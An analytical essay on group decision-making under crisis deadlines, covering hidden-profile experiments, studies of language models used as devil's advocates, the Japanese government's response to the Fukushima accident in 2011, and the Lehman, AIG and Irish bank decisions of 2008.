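Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information to hide his advantages, only about 18% did. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information, and they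 mentioned far more of the shared facts than the private ones.

Adding people can make this worse. In the example above, a fact known to everyone in a group of six would have a 95% chance of coming up, while a private fact would still have only a 40% chance. In a 1989 experiment with groups of three and six, Stasser and colleagues found that discussions covered 46% of the shared information and 18% of the unshared, with a larger gap in the groups of six. For logic problems with a provable answer, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found in 2006 that groups of three beat the best of three individuals working alone, and that groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. These results suggest that inviting another expert helps only if somebody makes sure the expert speaks. They don't give an ideal size for a crisis cabinet, which needs more knowledge than three people have.

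In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members began with different preferences did better, even when all those preferences were wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. This is probably the best experimental support for George's insistence on real differences among advisers. An assigned critic might also prolong the discussion, but cannot reveal facts that only other members know.

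### A language model in the meeting

Researchers have tried giving the critic's role to a large language model, which can produce objections in seconds and faces no career risk for dissenting. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added a devil's advocate of this kind to groups receiving recommendations from a separate AI system. When the model argued against those recommendations, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to rely on them. The participants did not find the work much more demanding.

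In 2025, Soohwan Lee and colleagues studied rank using 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member. A model supplied counterarguments in some of the discussions. Members, particularly the junior ones, were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome of those discussions. Greater satisfaction does not show that the decisions were better, and 12 groups is a very small sample.

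Both experiments used older models, so today's more capable ones might produce better arguments. They would still be critics by assignment, with the weakness that Nemeth found. A model also has only the information people give it. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and colleagues gave hidden-profile problems to groups of language models, and the groups did far worse than a single model that had all the facts.

### What a group can do before the deadline

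Stress makes organised dissent more necessary and harder to arrange. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but the experimenters told one of them to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and gave less thought to the consequences. A leader can therefore help simply by stating the deadline accurately.

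With only an hour or two, a leader can ask each person for the one relevant fact the others may not know, before anyone gives a recommendation. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more private information when members were told publicly who was the expert on what, so the leader should also say who knows what. The leader can withhold their own preference until the others have spoken. Assigning a devil's advocate takes minutes, as does consulting a language model if secrecy allows. If someone in the building really opposes the plan, inviting that person to the discussion is probably better than either.

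Two teams can write and exchange opposing cases within a day, as the ExComm's teams did, and people who have practised might manage it in an afternoon. An independent check of a military or financial plan usually takes days, because the checkers have to learn enough to challenge its authors. Full multiple advocacy has to be set up before a crisis begins, because a president cannot appoint advisers with different views, give them comparable staffs and establish a trusted custodian on the first morning.

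## How leaders find out what is happening: Fukushima in March 2011

A leader can hear every side of an argument and still decide badly if nobody in the room knows what is happening. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. At about five that afternoon, the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the head of the nuclear regulator, Nobuaki Terasaka, where the generators were. Terasaka could not tell him. Over the next four days Kan tried several ways of getting better answers, and people still disagree about whether he helped or did harm.

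### Five tasks for a leader

In *The Politics of Crisis Management*, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart, Eric Stern and Bengt Sundelius divide crisis leadership into five tasks. The second edition (2016) includes chapters on *Sense Making* and *Meaning Making*. Each task requires leaders to produce something different, and they tend to fail at each in a different way.

| Task | What the leader must produce | How it commonly fails |
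|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | A working picture of what is happening and what may follow | Reports come late, contradict each other or never leave the organisation that holds them |
| Deciding and coordinating | The choices only a leader can make, and a clear division of the remaining work | The leader takes over technical details, or each body waits for another to act |
| Meaning-making | A public account that people can believe and act on | Officials reassure people, and events then contradict them |
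| Accounting | An explanation to a body that can question it | Those involved blame each other or have kept poor records |
| Learning | Changes to plans, laws and organisations | Attention fades, or people prepare only for a repeat of the same event |

In practice a leader has to do several of these tasks at once. Kan had to order an evacuation, and his spokesman had to explain it on television, before either knew the state of the reactors.

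*The Crisis Approach*, by Boin and colleagues, adds early detection to the list, and Japan had already failed at that. Parliament's inquiry found in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the regulator and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power. TEPCO took no protective measures, and the regulator did not order any.

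### A basement, a mezzanine and the fifth floor

The government's own inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reconstructed the meetings in Kan's office almost hour by hour in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. Four minutes after the earthquake, Tetsuro Ito, the cabinet's crisis management chief, opened a response office in the officials' designated workplace, the Crisis Management Center in the basement of the prime minister's building. He called in senior officials from the ministries and later assigned them the response to the nuclear accident too, when they were already dealing with an earthquake and tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing.

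Kan went down at about 20:30, found the main room too noisy and crowded, and moved to a smaller room on the basement's mezzanine. The people who gathered there that night became the inner circle:

- Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary and government spokesman
- Banri Kaieda, the industry minister
- Tetsuro Fukuyama, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, and Goshi Hosono, a special adviser to Kan
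- Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body
- Eiji Hiraoka, deputy head of the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA)
- Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive

From the middle of the night, Kan worked mostly in his own office on the fifth floor, and the others went up to report. Mobile phones did not work in the Crisis Management Center, so on the evening of 12 March the group moved to a reception room next to Kan's office. Engineers from the reactor manufacturers joined them by about 13 March.

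This arrangement separated the people making decisions from the people collecting information. Ito often attended but could not stay because of the earthquake and tsunami, so his team downstairs did not fully know what the group had decided. Nobody invited the education ministry, which was responsible for forecasting where radiation would spread. The previous section's advice to ask everyone for facts the others may lack would not have helped here, because the person with the missing fact was in another building.

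### How news travelled from the plant

Under the official plan, the plant would report to TEPCO's head office, which would inform NISA's emergency centre, which would inform the prime minister's office. A headquarters at an "off-site centre" near the plant would coordinate the local response.

The off-site centre lost power and communications, and had no filters to keep out radioactive material. Its staff moved to the prefectural government's offices on 15 March. The local headquarters could not give instructions to towns until Kan delegated authority to it. NISA officials took a draft of the delegation to his office on the first afternoon but never asked him to approve it. After asking repeatedly what had happened to the document, the local staff decided to act as if Kan had approved it.

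TEPCO was short of senior people too. Its president, Masataka Shimizu, was away on business and did not reach the head office until about nine the next morning. The chairman was abroad and arrived seven hours later. The company had always expected to report to NISA, so when Kan asked for someone to brief him, it sent Takekuro and three colleagues, who thought they would explain the situation and leave. They became the main link between the company and the prime minister, working from mobile phones. Their head office often had little to tell them, since most of the plant's instruments had no power. When the building around the Unit 1 reactor exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, Kan's group learned of it from television.

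If each of the three steps in the planned chain passed on news promptly and accurately 80% of the time, the news would reach the prime minister only 51% of the time (0.8³). A second, independent route of the same quality would raise that to about 76% (1 − 0.49²). Takekuro's phone calls helped Kan less than this because many of them went to the same poorly informed head office.

TEPCO already had a much better route, a video link between its head office and the plant. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* reports that hardly anyone at NISA's emergency centre knew about it, although four or five TEPCO employees worked there full time. Nobody in Kan's group knew about the link until they visited TEPCO on 15 March.

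### Venting, and Kan's flight to the plant

The first decision was whether to declare a nuclear emergency, the legal step that sets up a national headquarters under the prime minister. Kaieda asked Kan to declare one at about 17:42 on 11 March. Kan asked about the reactors' output, the chance of an explosion and the wording of the law, which the officials had not brought with them. He then broke off for a short meeting with party leaders. The government issued the declaration at 19:03. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage in Unit 1 had begun about 15 minutes earlier. The Investigation Committee thought Kan should have declared the emergency first and asked his questions afterwards. That seems right, because the conditions for a declaration were plainly met and none of the answers would have changed that.

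Later that night, TEPCO, NISA and Kan's office all agreed that workers should vent Unit 1, releasing gas from the reactor's containment vessel to stop it from bursting, even though some radioactive material would escape. Without power, the workers had to do this by torchlight in rising radiation, using a manual with parts of its diagrams missing. TEPCO told NISA that the work was under way, but the National Diet of Japan's commission found no confirmation that anyone passed this on to the ministers. As the hours went by, the ministers came to distrust TEPCO.

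At about two in the morning, Kan decided to speak to the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, in person. Edano warned him that he would face political criticism. Kan replied that somebody had to go and look, and he believed he understood nuclear technology better than his ministers did. He left by helicopter with Madarame at about 6:15 and met Yoshida about an hour later. Workers finally vented the reactor at around 14:30.

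The two official inquiries disagree about the effect of this visit. The parliamentary commission concluded that it took up the operators' time and confused the line of command. The Investigation Committee concluded that it apparently did not affect the venting, but asked why Kan had not sent someone else. Both criticisms can be fair, since an hour of Yoshida's attention was valuable even if the visit did not delay the venting. Kan also took the government's chief nuclear adviser with him for part of that morning, when the ministers still in Tokyo might have needed him.

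### A question that became an order

By the evening of 12 March, the plant needed seawater to cool Unit 1. At 17:55 Kaieda ordered TEPCO to inject it, and he told Kan a few minutes later. Kan asked whether seawater might cause recriticality, a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Madarame did not rule it out, and Kan told the group to look into it further.

Shortly after seven, when the plant had just begun the injection, Takekuro telephoned Yoshida and pressed him to stop it while the prime minister's office considered the matter. Yoshida told his head office that he was suspending the work but quietly told his staff to carry on.

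The Investigation Committee blamed the experts more than Kan. Several people in the room understood reactors, but none of them told him that leaving the fuel without water was clearly more dangerous than the small chance of recriticality. Kan's question was reasonable for someone who did not know the answer. But TEPCO's representative treated it as a reason to stop the water injection, and only Yoshida's disobedience prevented any harm.

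According to the Investigation Committee, Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion as Kan's office before its advice arrived, so the advice made little difference. On the few occasions when they disagreed, TEPCO gave weight to the office's advice, which influenced what happened at the plant. The committee's other examples are the lowering of pressure in Unit 2 and the use of fresh water in Unit 3.

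### Evacuation without a forecast

Deciding how far to evacuate was properly the government's job. It ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave at 21:23 on 11 March, then extended the order to 10 km at 5:44 the next morning and to 20 km at 18:25 that evening. Only a fifth of the residents of the plant's host town knew about the accident when the first order came. About 150,000 people eventually left their homes. Some had to move several times, and some went to places with more radiation than the ones they had left.

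The group on the fifth floor also ordered a 10 km evacuation around a second plant, Fukushima Daini, at 17:39 on 12 March. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) found that the group gave the order because Unit 1 at Daiichi had exploded, without checking conditions at Daini, which were comparatively stable. The mistake added little to the area evacuated, because the 20 km zone around Daiichi announced within the hour covered nearly all the same land, but it shows how little the group knew about the state of either plant.

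Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive material would go. It normally needed data on how much the reactor was releasing, and the system that supplied this data had failed. SPEEDI's operators ran it with an arbitrary release of one unit instead, but many officials assumed that it was useless for planning evacuations without the real data. If the predicted dose in a town is *Q* × *k*, where *Q* is the unknown release and *k* depends on the wind and terrain, a run with *Q* set to 1 gives *k* for every town. Officials can use the results to see that one valley would receive ten times as much as another, but not to work out the actual dose in either. Such a forecast also depends on guessing when the release will happen, because the wind changes.

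The Investigation Committee concluded that these results could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. This modest claim is convincing, because a 20 km evacuation circle took no account of direction, and the people who fled towards the contamination had no way to know it. According to the newspaper account *The Prometheus Trap / 5 days in the Prime Minister's Office*, an official's computer forwarded the hourly results to the American forces in Japan until July. Kan, who learned of this in December, said, "I should have been the first to be told about the data."

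### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

On the night of 14 March, the fuel in Unit 2 was overheating, and Yoshida thought that everyone not needed to control the reactors should prepare to leave. Shimizu telephoned Terasaka, Kaieda and Edano to ask them to accept a possible evacuation, but did not clearly say that anyone would stay. Terasaka thought he meant to evacuate some of the workers, while Kaieda and Edano thought he meant all of them.

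The fifth-floor group debated this until about three in the morning. They did not know that conditions in Unit 2 had again allowed workers to inject water from around one o'clock. Edano then took the matter to Kan, who immediately said a full evacuation was unacceptable. Kan feared both Fukushima plants would go out of control. At about four, he asked Shimizu directly whether TEPCO intended to leave, and Shimizu said it did not.

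Kan had already decided that the government needed people inside TEPCO. He proposed a joint headquarters at the company's head office, with himself in charge and Kaieda and Shimizu as deputies, and Shimizu agreed. At about 5:30 Kan went there and told the staff that "when the very survival of Japan is at stake, evacuation is not an option". The joint headquarters had no legal status of its own, though Kan's advisers had found a legal power to order TEPCO to set one up if Shimizu refused. The government now got much better information because ministers could watch the video link.

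The parliamentary commission found it hard to accept that Kan had prevented a full withdrawal. It found no sign that TEPCO had decided on one, and the company's evacuation plan kept emergency workers on site. It blamed the misunderstanding mainly on TEPCO's habit of hinting at what it thought the government wanted instead of stating its own position. The Investigation Committee, which watched recordings of TEPCO's video conferences, was more cautious. In the recordings, one executive asked when "all the people" would leave, and Shimizu referred to a "final evacuation". But others were arranging for fire engines and planning to reconnect electricity the next day. The committee could not confirm that anyone had considered abandoning the plant, and could not fully explain why Shimizu and the ministers understood his calls so differently.

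Later that morning about 650 people left for Fukushima Daini and some 70 stayed behind. This matches what Yoshida said he had planned, but it doesn't prove that TEPCO never meant to withdraw everyone, since Kan had by then forbidden a full withdrawal. The evidence as a whole favours a misunderstanding. Kan was still right to refuse. His refusal may have prevented a far larger disaster if TEPCO did plan to pull out its operators, and otherwise it led only to an unpleasant scene and took up some of the managers' time. The mistake was to let the argument run for hours before anyone got a plain answer from Shimizu.

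### What the public heard

Kan's office did worse at meaning-making, or explaining the crisis to the public. On 12 March a NISA official, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core meltdown was possible at Unit 1. He was right, but NISA had not told the prime minister's office, which complained. NISA then began clearing its press announcements with Kan's office, and TEPCO did the same from the 13th. This delayed the announcements. According to the Investigation Committee, some NISA spokesmen started avoiding the word "meltdown". At a press conference on 14 March, one official declined to rule out a meltdown, and a colleague stepped in to say that things had not reached that stage.

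Edano's complaint was understandable, because a government spokesman can hardly explain an accident if he learns about it from another agency's press conference. NISA should have telephoned him at the same time as it told the public. Instead, the office required consent, which taught nervous officials to leave out the most important fact. The government also repeated that radiation would have "no immediate effect" on health. Listeners could take this to mean either that they were safe or that they would fall ill later.

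Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, describe crises as contests between rival accounts of what happened and who is to blame. In May 2011 Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister then in opposition, accused Kan of stopping the seawater injection. TEPCO also tried to blame Kan for the accident, according to *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*. Both accusations drew attention away from the years TEPCO and the regulator had failed to prepare.

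### Three inquiries and Kan's defence

The government's committee interviewed 772 people and parliament's commission interviewed 1,167. The public could watch almost all of the parliamentary commission's meetings online. A private foundation, the Rebuild Japan Initiative, paid for an independent commission of six experts, whose staff interviewed nearly 300 people, including Kan. TEPCO also investigated itself. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the four reports and finds that each sponsor expected the others to be biased, but that the investigators mostly identified the same underlying problems, except TEPCO's on some points. Their agreement is reassuring, but they all had to rely heavily on memory because the government's nuclear emergency headquarters had kept no minutes.

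The inquiries agreed less about Prime Minister Naoto Kan. The National Diet of Japan's commission said that his office's intervention had helped make the accident worse. It also said that, given how badly TEPCO had prepared, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. Both statements can be true only if the intervention's effect was small. The Investigation Committee thought that a prime minister who acts as a commander at the site is more likely to do harm than good, because he may confuse the people there and miss the decisions that are his to make.

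The independent commission also thought most of the intervention in the first days had caused needless confusion. One of its witnesses compared Kan's team to children playing football, all chasing the ball. But it gave Kan credit for demanding on 15 March that TEPCO not give up. Yoichi Funabashi, who led the foundation, said this demand had saved Japan. He was assuming that TEPCO might have abandoned the plant, which the two official inquiries doubted.

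Kan's defence was that he stepped in because the system had already failed. The local headquarters was not working, the regulator could not answer his questions, and TEPCO's reports came late or not at all. He said that meeting Yoshida had been useful, and he wrote in his memoir that he had feared having to evacuate Tokyo. Both official reports largely support him about the order of events, describing the breakdown of information as a cause of his involvement. His defence is weaker for particular choices, since it explains why he wanted his own source at the plant but not why he had to go there himself.

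In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Takekuro and another former TEPCO executive, Sakae Muto, on charges of professional negligence. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. Both cases depended on whether the executives should have foreseen such a tsunami, so the rulings provide little evidence about the decisions in Kan's office.

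In 2012 Japan replaced NISA, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a separate regulator, but it seems to have learned less about running a crisis from the top. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2021) said that the response to COVID-19 had again exposed the lack of an effective command structure in the prime minister's office and a bureaucracy that was slow to switch to emergency work.

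### When to go round the chain

A leader has good reason to bypass official channels when he must soon make a decision that only he can make and the people who should inform him cannot. Kan was in that position over the evacuation zones and the withdrawal, but not over injecting seawater, where Yoshida knew more and had the authority to act. Both official inquiries recommended roughly this division of responsibility, with the operator running the reactors and the government protecting people outside the plant. The Investigation Committee said ministers should be able to overrule the operator only if the operator's response was clearly wrong or inadequate.

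Bypassing officials also causes problems, even when it is justified. People at the site have to stop work to answer the telephone. The bypassed officials no longer know what the leader knows, as Ito's team found, so they become less useful. Subordinates may also mistake a leader's question for an order. The leader can reduce that risk by saying that work should continue while he waits for an answer.

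The easiest way around the problem was to send two or three competent people across Tokyo to TEPCO's head office, which Kan or NISA could have done on the first evening. They would have found the video link there and could have reported what they saw to both the fifth floor and the basement. The joint headquarters did this job well, but only after three reactors had melted down. The Investigation Committee pointed out that it also depended on luck, because TEPCO had its head office in Tokyo and some other Japanese nuclear operators are based elsewhere.

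## Decisions against a fixed deadline: the bank rescues of 2008

The officials who dealt with failing banks in the autumn of 2008 usually knew their deadline to the hour, unlike Kan at Fukushima, who never knew how long he had before the next reactor failed. They had to announce something before the markets opened, which gave them a night or a weekend to agree on it.

### What haste does to a group

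Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people under threat take in less information, leave control to fewer people, and then fall back on the response they know best. That response helps if the threat is familiar but can be disastrous if it is new. Staw and his co-authors based this argument on earlier studies and collected no data of their own. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still wanted researchers to clarify which threats make people rigid, and in what circumstances.

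Experiments on stress and time pressure have had mixed results. Driskell and Salas found in 1991 that stress made high-ranking group members pay more attention to their partners' information. But deadlines seem to make groups less patient with dissent. Also in 1991, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster had one member of an Israeli scout group argue for an unpopular camp site. The others judged the dissenter more harshly when the objection came just before the deadline than when it came early. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau found in 1999 that time pressure could make a group's decision better or worse, depending partly on what its members already preferred.

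't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) concluded in *Crisis Decision-Making* that the shift of decisions to the top of government, which many researchers expected in a crisis, is only one of several patterns. Departments may keep fighting each other, leaders may avoid deciding, and people on the spot may act alone, as Yoshida did when he kept pumping seawater. In 2008, power moved to the top much more clearly in Dublin than in New York, where a rescue needed the consent of people over whom nobody in the room had authority.

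### Why the markets set the deadline

A bank borrows money that it may have to repay tomorrow and lends it for years. Suppose a bank has €95 billion in loans and €5 billion in cash, and owes €94 billion. It is solvent because it owns €6 billion more than it owes. If its lenders demand €10 billion one morning, it is still solvent but illiquid, meaning it cannot find the cash in time. A central bank can help by lending it cash against its loans. But if those loans are worth 10% less than €95 billion, the bank has lost €9.5 billion and is insolvent, and another loan only postpones its failure. Officials cannot value thousands of loans in an evening, though they can count the bank's cash.

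Lenders who expect others to withdraw their money from a bank have good reason to withdraw first. Most cannot do so while the markets are closed, so a government has a few hours to change their minds.

| Decision | Deadline | Who settled it | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, 12–15 September | Asian markets opening on Sunday evening, New York time | US Treasury and Federal Reserve, with Barclays and the British regulator able to block a sale | None for a rescue |
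| AIG, 16 September | The company running out of cash, probably within a day | Federal Reserve, with Treasury support | A loan of up to $85 billion |
| Irish guarantee, 29–30 September | Markets opening on Tuesday | The prime minister and finance minister, with the cabinet consenting by telephone | A guarantee of about €440 billion of bank debts |
| British recapitalisation, 7–8 October | Markets opening on Wednesday | The prime minister and chancellor, with the Bank of England and the regulator | Up to £50 billion of capital in a package of about £500 billion |

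The sums are not directly comparable, because a government spends money on bank capital straight away, expects a loan to be repaid, and pays out on a guarantee only if a bank defaults.

### A weekend without a buyer

By early September 2008, investors doubted that the investment bank Lehman Brothers could survive. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), by the bankruptcy court's investigator, describes a plan that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York drafted on Wednesday 10 September. They would summon the heads of Wall Street's biggest firms with no more than two hours' notice, to prevent leaks, and give them until Asian markets opened to find money for Lehman. The New York Fed would decide how much it was willing to lend but keep the figure secret.

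Officials had two precedents for a rescue. The New York Fed wanted the bankers to think of the one in 1998, when it had brought together 14 firms that put $3.6 billion of their own money into a failing hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management. In March 2008, the New York Fed had itself lent $29 billion so that JPMorgan could take over the investment bank Bear Stearns.

On Friday evening, 12 chief executives arrived at the New York Fed. The treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told them, "Not one penny will come from the Government." Executives from Lehman and its possible buyers, Bank of America and Barclays, were deliberately left out. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, stayed in Washington in case he needed to call a board meeting to approve emergency lending. Christopher Cox, chairman of the securities regulator, later said most of the bankers probably took Paulson's refusal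 for a negotiating tactic.

On Saturday the bankers studied Lehman's books, complaining that they might be financing a bargain for a competitor. That evening Barclays told the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations. Under British rules, Barclays' shareholders would have to vote on the guarantee first. By Sunday the Wall Street firms had agreed to provide at least $20 billion, but Barclays and the FSA concluded by late afternoon or early evening that they could not approve the guarantee. Officials then told Lehman's board by telephone that it had to decide quickly whether to file for bankruptcy. Lehman filed at 1:45 on Monday morning.

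The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, blamed the British for refusing to waive the shareholder vote. The FSA replied that a weakened Barclays could have endangered the British financial system, and its chairman said there was no precedent for a waiver. The British position seems reasonable and should not have been a complete surprise. The plan of 10 September had listed shareholder approval and foreign regulators' consent as open questions, and the British chancellor, Alistair Darling, had warned Paulson on Friday about the risk to Barclays. Yet Baxter said the New York Fed learned only late on Sunday that the guarantee was a problem.

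Officials had also planned for bankruptcy, but they did not know that Lehman's London business got all its cash from its American parent. When the parent filed, British regulators took over the London business. On Monday, the Fed lent Lehman's American brokerage about $28 billion overnight to help wind it down.

Rating agencies downgraded the insurer AIG the same day, and it had to hand more cash and securities to its trading partners. Banks failed to arrange a private loan. On Tuesday the Fed offered to lend up to $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80% in the company, and AIG's board accepted that evening. Paulson later told Valukas that AIG owned sound insurance companies, whereas Lehman had no hard assets to lend against. In 2015 a federal court ruled that the Fed had no right to demand the shares, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who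 sued had no standing.

### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law (Money and Banking, *Financial Crisis*, 2018). The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, thought instead that officials had made "a conscious policy decision" (HousingWire, *Crisis panel chair*). In its final report (2011), the commission gave several reasons for the decision, including the lack of a buyer, fear of the political reaction and a mistaken belief that the financial system could cope. It said officials had used the legal argument to justify the decision afterwards. Three of the four dissenting commissioners thought officials would have saved Lehman if they had found a legal and workable way.

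The economist Laurence Ball examined the documents and interviews that the commission and Valukas had gathered. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, rejected the officials' claim that Lehman lacked enough collateral, the assets a borrower pledges against a loan. Ball (2018), in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, added that officials had discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but had hardly mentioned collateral or their legal authority. He also concluded that Paulson was the main decision-maker, although the law gave him no say over the Fed's lending.

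The law required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional reserve bank. In an exchange reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, Peter Conti-Brown reads this phrase as giving the Fed almost complete discretion. Philip Wallach replies that the Fed must actually believe the collateral is sound, and that the Fed thought Lehman was deeply insolvent. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis.

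Ball is more convincing about why the Fed refused to lend than about what a loan would have achieved. The plan of 10 September discussed other legal obstacles but raised no doubt about the Fed's power to lend. Eight days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for it, and did not say that the law had prevented a rescue. He later wrote that he and Paulson had been deliberately vague to avoid frightening the markets, which is plausible but does not explain why the plan raised no doubt about the Fed's authority. But even if the Fed had the authority to lend, a loan might not have saved Lehman. Bernanke recalled that Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, had warned him about "lending into a run", in which a loan pays off the creditors who leave first and the firm collapses anyway.

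### The night in Dublin

On Monday 29 September 2008, Anglo Irish Bank, which had lent heavily to property developers, was running out of cash. In *Chapter 7* of its report to the Irish parliament, the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis pieced together that night's events mostly from memories, because nobody had kept official minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between 18:00 and 19:00 | The prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, begin meeting the central bank governor, the regulator, the attorney general and senior officials |
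| 18:37 | A finance official, Kevin Cardiff, emails the government's advisers, Merrill Lynch, to say that the discussion is turning to a broad guarantee |
| 21:11 | Another finance official receives the central bank's draft announcement of a six-month guarantee |
| About 21:30 | The heads of the two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, arrive |
| About 23:00 | Cowen judges that the cabinet cannot meet in person |
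| 1:20 to 1:50 | Ministers consent by telephone |
| About 3:30 | Bank of Ireland's chief executive leaves |

Officials had been preparing for a banking crisis for more than a year. According to the Joint Committee's *Chapter 6*, the finance department, central bank and regulator formed a standing group in July 2007. That December they spent an afternoon rehearsing a crisis involving a single troubled borrower. Government lawyers drafted a bill for nationalising a bank, but nobody asked them to draft a law that would let the state wind one up.

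By that night, the main choice was between a guarantee for all six Irish-owned banks and a guarantee combined with nationalising Anglo and perhaps a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide. Cardiff argued for nationalisation. Cowen thought it would make the state responsible for all of a bank's debts indefinitely, whereas a guarantee could expire. He and Lenihan talked privately outside the room, then returned and said they would recommend the guarantee alone. Patrick Honohan, who later became governor of the central bank, said Lenihan had told him he was overruled, but Cardiff remembered Lenihan saying that he had agreed. The question can't be settled because there are no minutes and Lenihan has since died.

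Two officials from the National Treasury Management Agency, which borrows for the Irish state, spent the evening in the next room. Their agency had stopped placing money with any bank in August 2007, but Cowen, then finance minister, later ordered it to resume deposits with four Irish banks. One of the two officials, Brendan McDonagh, told the inquiry that nobody could give him any detail about the quality of Anglo's and Irish Nationwide's assets. Cardiff told ministers that the agency disagreed, but they did not hear McDonagh himself answer the regulator, who was telling them that all six banks were solvent.

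The bankers also had doubts. They expected the government to dismantle Anglo within days, so they asked it to drop a sentence from its announcement that said all the institutions were solvent. AIB's chairman, Dermot Gleeson, later said that he had thought Irish Nationwide was "irretrievably broke". The government removed the sentence, but nobody seems to have asked the bankers which competitors they thought were insolvent.

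### Thirteen ministers on the telephone

Irish practice allows an "incorporeal" cabinet meeting, in which ministers approve a decision without gathering. An official told their private offices to expect a call, and the ministers consented within about half an hour. In a cabinet of fifteen, Cowen and Lenihan needed the agreement of up to thirteen others. If officials rang them one after another, each call averaged little more than two minutes. The ministers could ask questions, but they could not hear one another's doubts or compare what officials had told them.

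John Gormley, who led the Green Party in the coalition, pointed out that any minister could have insisted on a full meeting, but a minister woken after one in the morning was poorly placed to do so. Cowen told the inquiry that he should have called the cabinet in, even at six in the morning. That would still have been before the markets opened, so the deadline does not justify consulting ministers by telephone instead.

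The guarantee had also grown during the night. The central bank's draft covered deposits and lending between banks for six months. The final version lasted two years and also covered most of the banks' bonds, including dated subordinated debt, whose holders accept a greater risk of loss in return for higher interest. Officials wanted a message investors could not misunderstand, and thought subordinated debt was too small a share of the total to matter much.

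On 2 October parliament passed a law allowing the guarantee, and the banks were not legally covered until 29 October. The government in theory had a month to change its mind, but the announcement was practically irreversible long before the guarantee took legal effect. Depositors had begun moving money into the guaranteed banks at once, and Cardiff thought that withdrawing the promise would have been extraordinarily risky.

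### Was there really only one night?

The inquiry found that Anglo would have opened on Tuesday even without a guarantee. The central bank had arranged emergency loans, and AIB and Bank of Ireland had each offered to lend Anglo €5 billion until the weekend if the government guaranteed repayment. The governor, John Hurley, still feared that word of the emergency lending would leak and start a run on every Irish bank. News had also arrived that evening that the American House of Representatives had rejected Paulson's plan to rescue Wall Street.

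Suppose ministers think there is a 20% chance that a bank is insolvent, in which case guaranteeing it would cost €30 billion. The expected cost of a guarantee is then €6 billion. If they keep the bank going for a week while accountants examine it, they can limit the loss from insolvency to €10 billion, which reduces the expected cost to €2 billion. But waiting may set off a run that costs €40 billion. If *p* is the chance of a run, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of euros, is 40*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is less than 6 only if *p* is below about 10.5%. The case for waiting therefore depends on the risk of a run, which Hurley thought was high.

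In October 2008 the Bank of England lent billions to the failing Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, and kept the loans secret for more than a year. This makes Hurley's fear look less well founded, although the Bank of England could create pounds, while Ireland's central bank could not freely create euros.

Ireland held three main inquiries. Honohan, Donovan and colleagues (2010), in *The Irish Banking Crisis*, accepted that the government needed an extensive guarantee, but criticised it for covering existing long-term bonds and subordinated debt. According to The Irish Times' *Guarantee narrowed resolution options*, Honohan found that subordinated debt first appeared in a note from the last days of September. Nyberg, in *Misjudging Risk*, found that the authorities had poor information about the banks and had missed the danger partly because of groupthink. The Joint Committee also judged the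 information on the banks' health inadequate, but confirmed that the regulator and the central bank had told the government the banks were solvent.

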